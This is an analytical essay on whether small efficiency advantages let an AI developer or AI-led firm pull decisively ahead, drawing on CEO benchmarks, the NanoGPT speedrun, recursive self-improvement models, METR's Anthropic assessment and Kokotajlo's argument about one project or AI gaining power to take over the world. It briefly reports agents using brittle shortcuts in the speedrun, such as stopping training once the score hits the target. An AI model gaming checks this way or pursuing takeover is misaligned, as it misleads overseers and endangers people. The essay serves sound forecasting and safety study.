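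They compare two hypothetical firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. An AI adviser can simulate the effects of a decision, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explain them in terms that people can check.

An AI chief executive would differ most from a human one if it chose strategies that nobody could explain simply. The nearest equivalent in chess is a queen sacrifice whose only justification is an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. The company would benefit only if it followed the strategy blindly to the end. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and doubt that a sensible board would trust one.

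Chess gives some reason to question the fair comparison, though. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner would add nothing. If business strategy went the same way, a human chief executive would eventually be no help and might slow the firm down.

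### Test scores and chief executives

Barak and Edelman also argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, chief executives should come from the top 0.1% on tests of that ability. Their data come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked Swedish men's army enlistment tests to their later occupations and earnings. The army scored cognitive ability and leadership separately, each from 1 to 9.

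| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
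| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |

The heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but had lower cognitive scores. They scored a little less than one standard deviation above the average man, whereas a man in the top 0.1% would score about three above. This is good evidence that companies do not choose their leaders mainly for cognitive ability.

It is much weaker evidence that the ability has little value in the job. Companies look for several qualities at once, and the heads of large companies had the highest leadership scores in the table. Someone can be among the cleverest people in the country and still lack the experience, judgement or ambition to run a large company. Selecting for all of these qualities together lowers the average score on any one of them, even if a higher score always helps. According to Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't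 necessarily the smartest in the company*, the head of a large company often has more than a hundred subordinates who score higher on the qualities we associate with managers.

The comparison among chief executives also supports the opposite conclusion. Those who ran bigger companies had higher cognitive scores and much higher pay. We would expect this if the ability made them better at the job, though it doesn't prove that it did.

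The test has limits too. Dal Bó and colleagues used results for men born between 1951 and 1980, nearly all of whom took the test at 18 or 19, long before most of them could have run a large company. The highest score, a 9, covers the top 4%, so we can't tell from the data whether someone in the top 0.1% does better than someone who only just reached a 9. Most importantly, every manager in the data reads and thinks at roughly human speed, so we can learn very little from the results about a system that can read all of a company's records within hours.

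### Many short decisions

An AI could gain an advantage by making thousands of ordinary decisions a little better, and much faster and more cheaply, than a rival. The strongest replies to Barak and Edelman rely on this possibility, which doesn't require the AI to see far into the future.

One reader who replied to the essay used Amazon as an example. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, could perhaps read a thousand pages of summarised reports in a day. The reader estimated very roughly that an AI could take in thirty million times as much, including detailed records of what every customer did. It might notice patterns that the summaries leave out and use them to set prices, place advertisements or coordinate departments that don't know what the others are doing.

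A firm can check most decisions like these within days, well before the world becomes unpredictable. They also resemble the rounds in the repeated contest. If faster decisions increase the number of rounds in a year from 101 to 1,001, a firm with a 52% chance of winning each round will finish ahead 90% of the time instead of 66%, without any improvement in its judgement.

Barak and Edelman can reply that a human-led firm could use the same short-term systems. This is a reasonable answer to whether people or AI will be in charge, but it doesn't settle which firm will win. A firm whose short-term systems are 5% better has the edge whether a person or an AI runs it.

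Their argument implies that a lead is more likely to come from engineering than from strategy. AI research consists largely of tasks whose results a developer can check quickly, such as getting a program to run or making training cheaper. If Barak and Edelman are right about where AI is most useful, slightly more efficient methods could still matter a good deal to an AI developer, even if slightly better long-range strategy doesn't.

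Another reply is that a planner only needs to predict slightly better than its opponent. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead may be able to choose when to attack, and a trader whose price forecasts are slightly more accurate can make a fortune. A small gain in foresight can matter a lot when much depends on one decision. But a trader who bets heavily on a slight edge is in the same position as the firm that stakes 10% of its wealth each round.

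Some plans also work without much foresight. Money, computer chips, skilled staff and allies are useful in almost any future, so a developer can accumulate them without knowing exactly what it will need them for. The chaos argument does little to rule out a lead built this way.

A comment on Barak and Edelman's essay questions whether scientists and engineers really have short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. AI developers face similar choices when they commit staff and computing power to research that may take years to produce results. Long-range judgement could be quite valuable in these decisions, but they are also the ones developers get the least practice at and the slowest feedback on.

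### AI in charge of simulated companies

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) reports that in earlier tests of language models as managers, leading models could write coherent business strategies but had trouble adapting them and responding to competitors.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had each model run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with a million dollars and no customers. The model set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers. It couldn't see how satisfied its customers were or how much they would pay, so it had to infer both from sales, cancellations and social media posts.

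Counting only each model's best run, just Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than a million dollars. All the models did worse than a rule-based program that used no language model. The strongest models wrote elaborate code to forecast cancellations and future cash, but even they did not consistently make a profit. This fits Barak and Edelman's claim that simple rules are hard to beat when the environment is noisy and feedback is slow.

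In a later test, *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) had AI managers run eight competing companies in one simulated market for 500 days. The companies had identical resources, including $500,000 in cash, and each manager could revise its prices, stock, marketing and investment every seven days. The researchers ran the market with eight language models, then replaced each model in turn with a fixed rule they had chosen after testing candidates in 75 simulated worlds.

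GPT-6 Astra gained about $117,000 on average and GPT-5.6 Sol about $98,000, while Qwen 3.8 Max roughly broke even. The fixed rule lost about $47,000, which was worse than these three models but better than the other five. The worst model lost about $435,000 on average and went bankrupt in more than a third of its runs.

Of the two leaders, Astra kept cutting surplus stock and unused capacity, while Sol spent more on marketing and capacity, sold more, and then scaled back as demand weakened. Neither seems to have won through deep plans. Yan and colleagues hypothesize that matching spending to actual demand helps explain the profits. If they are right, the advantage came mostly from many modest corrections, as one would expect from the replies to Barak and Edelman.

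The test also shows that the most profitable company doesn't necessarily gain the most on its rivals. When Astra replaced the fixed rule, its company did about $116,000 better, but its seven rivals also each did about $50,000 better on average. When Sol replaced the rule, its company did about $132,000 better and its rivals each did about $32,000 worse on average. Sol therefore gained about $163,000 on the average rival, compared with about $66,000 for Astra, even though Astra ranked first overall. These averages come from only three versions of the market, and Sol's effect on its rivals varied across the three.

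Neither simulation compares an AI chief executive with a person who has AI advisers, so Barak and Edelman's thought experiment still needs a direct test. The simulated companies also can't use their profits to improve their management. They can invest in their products, but the same model makes the decisions on day one and day 500. An AI developer, however, can use its gains to build a better model.

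## Small efficiency gains in AI research and whether they feed on themselves

The clearest public example of small gains multiplying in AI research is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The rules fix the hardware (eight Nvidia H100 chips) and the quality the finished model must reach, but contestants can change almost everything else. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. That is a 33-fold speedup, or a compounded average of about 4.4% per record.

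The total speedup was 33-fold because each improvement applied to a program that already contained the earlier ones. If each record had instead added 4.4% of the original speed, the total would have been only 4.6-fold.

### What a 1% improvement costs

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much human work went into the records. Two of the most active contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it, then raised the results by 58% because its estimates for those six were too low. Together the two methods suggest roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, a 5% edge in this contest takes one person about two weeks.

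METR estimates that all 82 records took about 1,650 hours, but the true total could easily be higher. The estimate leaves out around 500 hours that one contributor reported spending over a year thinking and chatting about ideas.

Progress was also much cheaper at the beginning. The first 18 records came mostly from techniques that others had already developed, and a 1% speedup cost only about $200. In an earlier note, METR (2026) sorted the records by whether contributors invented the idea, adapted it or imported it. An invented change took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% speedup as an imported one, so catching up was much easier than leading.

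From the nineteenth record on, most of the ideas were original. None cut the time by more than 8%, but together they cut the remaining time by 57%. The effort needed for each 1% reduction hardly changed as the time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which is surprising if ideas get harder to find. The contributors said that their tools and intuitions had improved while fewer ideas remained, and the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and one doubling of speed is limited evidence.

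The contest also uses a model that is tiny by current standards. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* points out that the contest therefore cannot capture improvements whose value depends on scale. Still, some of the contest's ideas are now used elsewhere. Contestants invented Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and developers of other models have since adopted it widely.

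### Gains that AI finds

METR then tested whether AI agents could do the same work alone. It started six models from the 78th record, gave each 32 chips, and let them spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran their programs again. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, equivalent to one or two ordinary human contributions.

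Some of the agents' ideas were good. For example, GPT-5.5 used its training logs to find that the program loaded data inefficiently, then rewrote the loading code, a change the contest's maintainer called the "coolest one." But the agents also relied on brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the model's score reached the target. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

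METR compares agents with people by finding the budget at which both would make the same progress, which it calls the expenditure horizon. For Opus 4.8, this was about $3,300. Agents make more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. A person with the full $10,000 could expect a speedup of about 4%. The agents tended to find easy gains early and then kept trying variations on the same settings.

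This probably understates what AI can do now. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which were too new or came out soon afterwards. The study also measured AI working alone, whereas most AI researchers work with AI.

Developers have also reported gains in their own commercial systems. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests keep the best ones. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes the company's May 2025 announcement that AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in training its Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the whole training by 1%. The overall gain was smaller because the calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time. OpenAI reported a larger gain in running its models, where a helper model made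 text generation over 15% more efficient. GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the helper model's training.

### Accumulation without feedback

The speedrun shows that small gains can add up to a large one, but its gains did very little to produce further gains. A small language model that trains in 85 seconds is no better at inventing training methods than one that takes 45 minutes. Faster training does let contestants test ideas more quickly, but one contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Progress came from people putting in more hours and would have stopped if they had quit.

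If efficiency gains don't lead to further gains, a developer can pull ahead only by continuing to find more of them than its rivals. If a laboratory becomes 1% more efficient every week and its rival becomes 0.9% more efficient, the gap after a year is about 5%.

AI research begins to feed back on itself when the models it produces also do research. A more efficient way to train a leading model lets its developer build a more capable one with the same chips, and that model can help find the next improvement. Whether this leads to acceleration depends on how large each improvement is compared with the one that led to it.

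### What closes the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for the loop to accelerate without more people or chips:

d + c × h > 1

If existing algorithms are 1% better, new improvements arrive d% faster, leaving aside any help from AI. The value of d is low when ideas get harder to find. The same 1% improvement also makes AI c% more capable, and each 1% increase in AI capability makes improvements arrive h% faster. The left-hand side is the exponent p in the growth equation dY/dt = kY^p, split into parts that researchers can try to measure.

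Suppose d is 0.4, c is 0.8 and h is 0.7. The total is 0.96, and progress gradually slows. If h rises to 0.8, the total is 1.04 and progress speeds up by itself. These invented numbers illustrate how a modest change in one link can matter a lot when the loop is near the threshold.

The condition is stricter than the one in Irving John Good's argument. AI could do all the research and still fail to accelerate progress if the difficulty of finding further improvements rose fast enough. The loop could also pass the threshold while people still did some of the work.

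Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, look at the case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort to date, a number they call r. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, which produces a software intelligence explosion.

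The table shows how different values of r would affect the pace of progress and a developer whose software is 5% more efficient than a rival's. It assumes that the first doubling takes two months, that twice as many AI researchers get work done twice as fast, and that neither developer copies the other.

| r | Time for ten doublings | Leader's edge after the follower's tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
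| 0.8 | 49 months | 0.9% |
| 1 | 20 months | 5% |
| 1.2 | 13 months | 17% |
| 2 | 7 months | 19 times the follower's level |

At an r of 1.2, software improves about a thousandfold in little more than a year, but a 5% advantage grows to only 17% in that time. At an r of 2, the same advantage becomes enormous. So a software intelligence explosion could transform the world while leaving a small lead fairly small, and evidence that r is above 1 wouldn't by itself show that a slightly better developer will pull far ahead of the rest.

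In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Both estimates assume that AI has already automated AI research. They also depend heavily on judgements about r and about how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, neither of which anyone has measured well.

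In the milder outcome, where three years of ordinary progress happen in one year, a developer three months behind would be missing the equivalent of nine months of ordinary progress. If ten years of progress happened in one year, the same developer would be missing two and a half years' worth.

### When half the work doesn't speed up

The main objection is that any work AI cannot speed up becomes a bottleneck in AI research. If a project takes 100 hours and AI does half of it ten times faster, the project still takes 55 hours, so it is only 1.8 times faster.

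But the same calculation implies that automating the remaining work becomes more and more valuable. If AI does nine-tenths of a project ten times faster, the whole project speeds up 5.3 times. A developer could see modest benefits for years, then much bigger ones as AI takes over the last few tasks. Two developers with almost equally good AI could also progress at quite different speeds if only one had sped up the slowest step.

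Experiments are the most likely bottleneck. AI researchers can write code for a new training method in minutes, but they have to train a model with it to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and the supply of chips stayed the same, many of their ideas would have to wait for chips to become available before they could be tested.

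How much limited computing power would slow AI research depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, research staff could replace computing power quite easily. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments needed at the frontier, staff could hardly replace it at all. Data from four companies over eleven years are too limited to show which result is right, and no company in that period had AI that could do much of the research.

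There are some good replies to the objection. Better researchers choose better experiments, catch mistakes before running them, and learn more from small models. Efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs. The speedrun's contestants can now do about 33 training runs in the time one used to take. A developer whose AI improves can also earn more money and buy more chips, although this takes longer than changing software.

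None of these replies removes the limit. Small experiments can be misleading about large models, and METR points out that some improvements to frontier training may be impossible to judge until a developer has spent millions of dollars on computing. The speedrun agents also used their chips poorly. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, whereas the two contributors had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing for all their records. The agents had little of the good judgement that seems to save a lot of computing power.

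A loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. Progress is rapid until the improved part needs almost no resources, and then the other part limits further progress. Some improvements also have little room to grow. A calculation that runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip, however good the AI that works on it.

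Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open language models, uses "lossy self-improvement" in a 2026 essay of that name to describe progress in which AI helps build better AI but friction reduces the gains. These losses can stop the process when feedback is only just strong enough to sustain itself. If each gain would otherwise produce a further gain 1.2 times as large, losing a quarter of it leaves 0.9, and the process fades out. If the original figure is 2, the same loss leaves 1.5, and the process continues to accelerate. AI could reduce some of the losses, for example by finding faulty experiments sooner, but it cannot do much about a chip shortage in a few weeks.

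### How much research AI does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) calls the change over a year "nothing short of a paradigm shift".

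The increase is remarkable, but Claude still leads only a quarter of the work. If it had done that quarter instantly and nothing else had changed, Anthropic's research would have been about 1.35 times faster. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code to serve models to users. This unevenness is what we would expect if the bottleneck objection is right, but the average is rising fast enough to count against treating any particular weakness as permanent.

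Volume of code is another measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day to its programs as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argues that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. In the simplest version of the model, productivity is multiplied by 8 raised to the power of coding's share of the work. Researchers become twice as productive if coding is a third of their work, and 2.8 times as productive if it is half.

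These figures are higher than the 1.8 in the bottleneck calculation because researchers can change what they do. When code takes less effort to produce, they can write programs that previously weren't worth the effort. But the estimate depends on how useful the extra code is, and METR itself warns that lines of code are difficult to translate into research productivity.

A randomised experiment would be better evidence. In a pilot described in November 2026, METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster. Such comparisons could eventually measure how much a more capable AI speeds up research, the part of the feedback loop that researchers know least about.

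### Anthropic's pace in October 2026

The best evidence on whether all this speeds up AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews with employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff and AI use.

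Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

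METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of about twice as fast. METR is very unsure about the split and thinks other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise little change in the rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased internal models make that explanation much harder to maintain. The finding surprised some specialists, including the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

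Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has METR's conclusion on the most disputed part of the question without the data behind it. Anthropic's stated aim also implies that it believes its rivals don't already know some of its methods.

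Anthropic was slightly more cautious in public, saying in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR used figures from the private version of the same document to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of the main indicators. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

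When METR included models from all developers, progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times the old pace and its competitors at about 1.4, it gains roughly half a year of progress at the old pace on them every year. But METR offers two other explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. We would need more direct evidence to tell whether rivals are keeping pace.

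### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

A doubling in the speed of AI research could be a one-time gain or the start of an explosion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has probably already met its own definition of dramatic acceleration, which is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because one measured increase in speed isn't enough to determine whether the next will take more or less time.

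In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate by itself. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the actual gain has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising lately.

On those numbers, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. This is compatible with METR's finding. In their model, if the number of people and chips keeps growing at a steady rate, feedback at 60% strength eventually makes algorithms improve 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as they would without AI's help. AI research could therefore run at twice its old speed or more and still slow down if the growth in people and chips stopped. At 90% strength the multiplier would be ten, so stronger feedback would greatly speed up progress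 even before the loop could sustain itself.

The estimate is very uncertain because it combines an imperfect index with engineers' impressions of their own productivity. In a July note about the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as very loose and says that no proposed bottleneck is supported by overwhelming evidence. The note does not rule out a rapid and prolonged acceleration.

Acceleration can also have causes other than feedback. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several possible curves to four measures of AI ability and checked which best predicted results not used in the fitting. Three of the measures, including the Epoch index and the length of tasks that AI can complete, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have driven it. A new kind of model can speed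 up progress even if earlier AI did not make it easier to invent, so the result is stronger evidence that progress has sped up than that it is feeding on itself.

### The missing discoveries

If AI is speeding up the search for better algorithms, we might expect to see it in public records of algorithms. METR's August 2026 study looked for changes in the rate of discovery in three areas. The rate rose sharply in software security. Developers of the widely used program curl disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, and the count for the encryption library OpenSSL rose from 6 to 39 by early August. Discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated too, though this was harder to measure.

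Efficiency records had not clearly accelerated. METR examined seven long-running series, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and software for solving scheduling and planning problems. AI had contributed to a few of the records, but the rate of improvement did not change in any of the series as visibly as it had for vulnerabilities. Stockfish, for instance, continued to gain about 50 Elo points a year, almost entirely from human work.

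This is a problem for the idea that small efficiency gains already feed on themselves, because that loop depends on AI improving efficiency. METR called it "somewhat of a puzzle". People may have spent much more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than to improve chess programs. The best discoveries may also be secret, since a developer that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason not to share it. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help with building frontier language models, so outside researchers can't use its full abilities for that work.

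The public record ended before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and both may be accurate. A company with more chips, better internal models and thousands of its own training problems could be accelerating while volunteers working on old benchmarks are not. The slow public series would then be weak evidence about progress at the frontier, and a sign of how far private research has moved away from public work.

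Some forecasters have changed their minds since the assessment. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, whose 2018 post made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. His new view is a judgement about the same partly secret evidence, so it doesn't count as a separate measurement.

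### What a six-week delay changes

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay.

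The difference makes sense if a large training run is only one of many things that determine the pace of progress. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so its existing models can keep finding improvements for the delayed run. The chips set aside for the run can do other work in the meantime, and other developers don't have to wait.

The estimate comes from a model and depends on how much research can continue without the new system. It also concerns when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not Anthropic's position relative to its rivals. Still, it suggests that the dates of training runs are a poor guide to who is ahead. A developer may lose very little by starting its next run six weeks late if its research continues, but slightly worse methods could put it further behind with every round even if it starts on time.

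## Whether a lead of months survives copying

The third premise is that rivals do not obtain an efficiency gain in time to stop the leader from turning it into a decisive advantage. In most of the examples so far, nobody could copy the leader, but AI developers copy each other constantly, and a follower usually ends up months behind. How much those months matter depends on how fast capability is growing.

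### From months to capability

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's equals 2^(lag / doubling time). A six-month lead therefore makes the leader 1.19 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every two years, but 8 times as capable if it doubles every two months.

| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a fixed six-month lag | Lag that keeps the ratio at 1.19 |
|---|---|---|
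| 2 years | 1.19 | 6 months |
| 1 year | 1.41 | 3 months |
| 6 months | 2 | 6 weeks |
| 2 months | 8 | 2 weeks |

The dispute over copying is largely about whether a follower's lag stays fixed or shrinks in step with the doubling time. A follower that needs six months to hire people or build a data centre will probably still need six months when research speeds up. But if it needs six months because it has to redo the leader's research, it will need much less time once its own AI does research ten times faster.

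A lead of eight months can already make a large difference. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 13 times better. It would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. This difference would add up quickly in a project with many steps, though it doesn't make GPT-5.5 13 times as productive.

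### The case for hoarding

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the best-known argument that a lead of months could be enough. Christiano had said he expected the future to be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and many people concluded that no single project would get far ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast but still saw at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world.

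Kokotajlo estimated that a lead of about 30 years would have been decisive during the Industrial Revolution. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were obsolete about a decade later. A modern fighter plane could shoot down planes built 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months.

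In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that the German tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have conquered western Europe first and adapted its economy within a year or two. Another reader pointed out that the 30-year figure was based on countries that already made up a sizeable part of the world, whereas a project spending a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. Both objections make the figure seem rather doubtful, especially for a company.

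Kokotajlo argued that a project can stay ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He was answering the usual objection to forecasts like his, which is that no project can innovate that fast. Suppose each project can either publish an innovation or keep it private. If the world has published 900 innovations, the leader has kept 50 private and each of ten rivals has kept 20, the leader can use 950 and each rival 920. The leader is ahead of every rival even though the rivals have kept 200 between them.

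A project that hoards innovations has to avoid leaks and survive without selling what it knows. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than AI research, because people and institutions would still work at their usual pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy is harder to seal than one company. A parent company can cover a project's losses, as DeepMind's did when it was losing about a billion dollars a year in 2019.

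In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, and a one-year lead narrows to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But half a year at 10 to 100 times that pace is 5 to 50 years, so the lead passes his 30-year threshold only towards the faster end of the range.

### Christiano's objections

Christiano replied that hoarding would slow a project down. A company sells access to its inventions and can spend the money on inventing more. AI projects could go without sales in 2019 because they had little of value to sell. Once AI greatly increases what people can produce, a project that refuses to sell will give up enormous sums and fall behind in computing power and everything else it has to buy.

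Christiano also thought that AI progress depended more on computing power, energy and data than on a few brilliant people exchanging ideas. A project with more computing power than all the others combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and would look more like a coalition of states than a company.

Kokotajlo suggested that a project might need only more computing power than any single rival. Christiano answered that this would imply a "really gigantic market failure". If size brought such overwhelming benefits, investors could make a fortune by combining the smaller projects, and we would have to explain why they hadn't. He accepted that a major country could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up.

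In the most useful reply to the point about trade, another commenter suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without handing over the software, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI developers now do roughly this, charging for access to their models but keeping most of their training methods secret. Christiano was right that they would want to trade, but they can earn money from an innovation without explaining it to their rivals.

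### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo found a more basic mistake while preparing a better version of the essay. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) first repairs the argument. For much of history, a 30-year lead was probably not enough to dominate the world, but during and after the Industrial Revolution it was. This suggests that the lead required gets shorter as progress speeds up, and that 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a takeoff 10 to 100 times as fast. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and a project that starts with one and keeps it for a few years will be able to dominate.

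The flawed step in Kokotajlo's argument is the claim that a project has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead. He confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks and the rival finds 100 a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If everyone then innovates ten times faster, the rival will need only about five weeks to find 100 ideas. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the rival lacks.

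Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Likewise, the leader's lead in time stays the same if all projects hoard all their ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind pushed both cars equally. The distance between them still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

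If both projects are equally good at turning old ideas into new ones, the remaining lead can be estimated from the share of the leader's ideas that come from public research. If that share is 90%, a three-year lead shrinks to about four and a half months by the time progress is ten times faster. If it is 50%, about eleven months remain. The leader keeps the full three years only if it relies entirely on its own ideas.

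Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. His original conclusion, that a soft takeoff could still lead to a decisive advantage, could still be true, but he now saw a strong force against it whenever many projects contribute to progress. The exception was a concentrated takeoff, in which he thought a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage. He also still thought such an advantage was probably more likely than in earlier periods of rapid progress, because spying and leaks would not speed up as much as AI progress.

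### How methods get out

Publication is the easiest way to pass on a method. In the NanoGPT speedrun, importing an idea took about an eighth as much effort as inventing one. Developers can stop their methods from spreading this way by publishing less, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's findings. A leader that does this still benefits from everyone else's published work, as in Kokotajlo's model.

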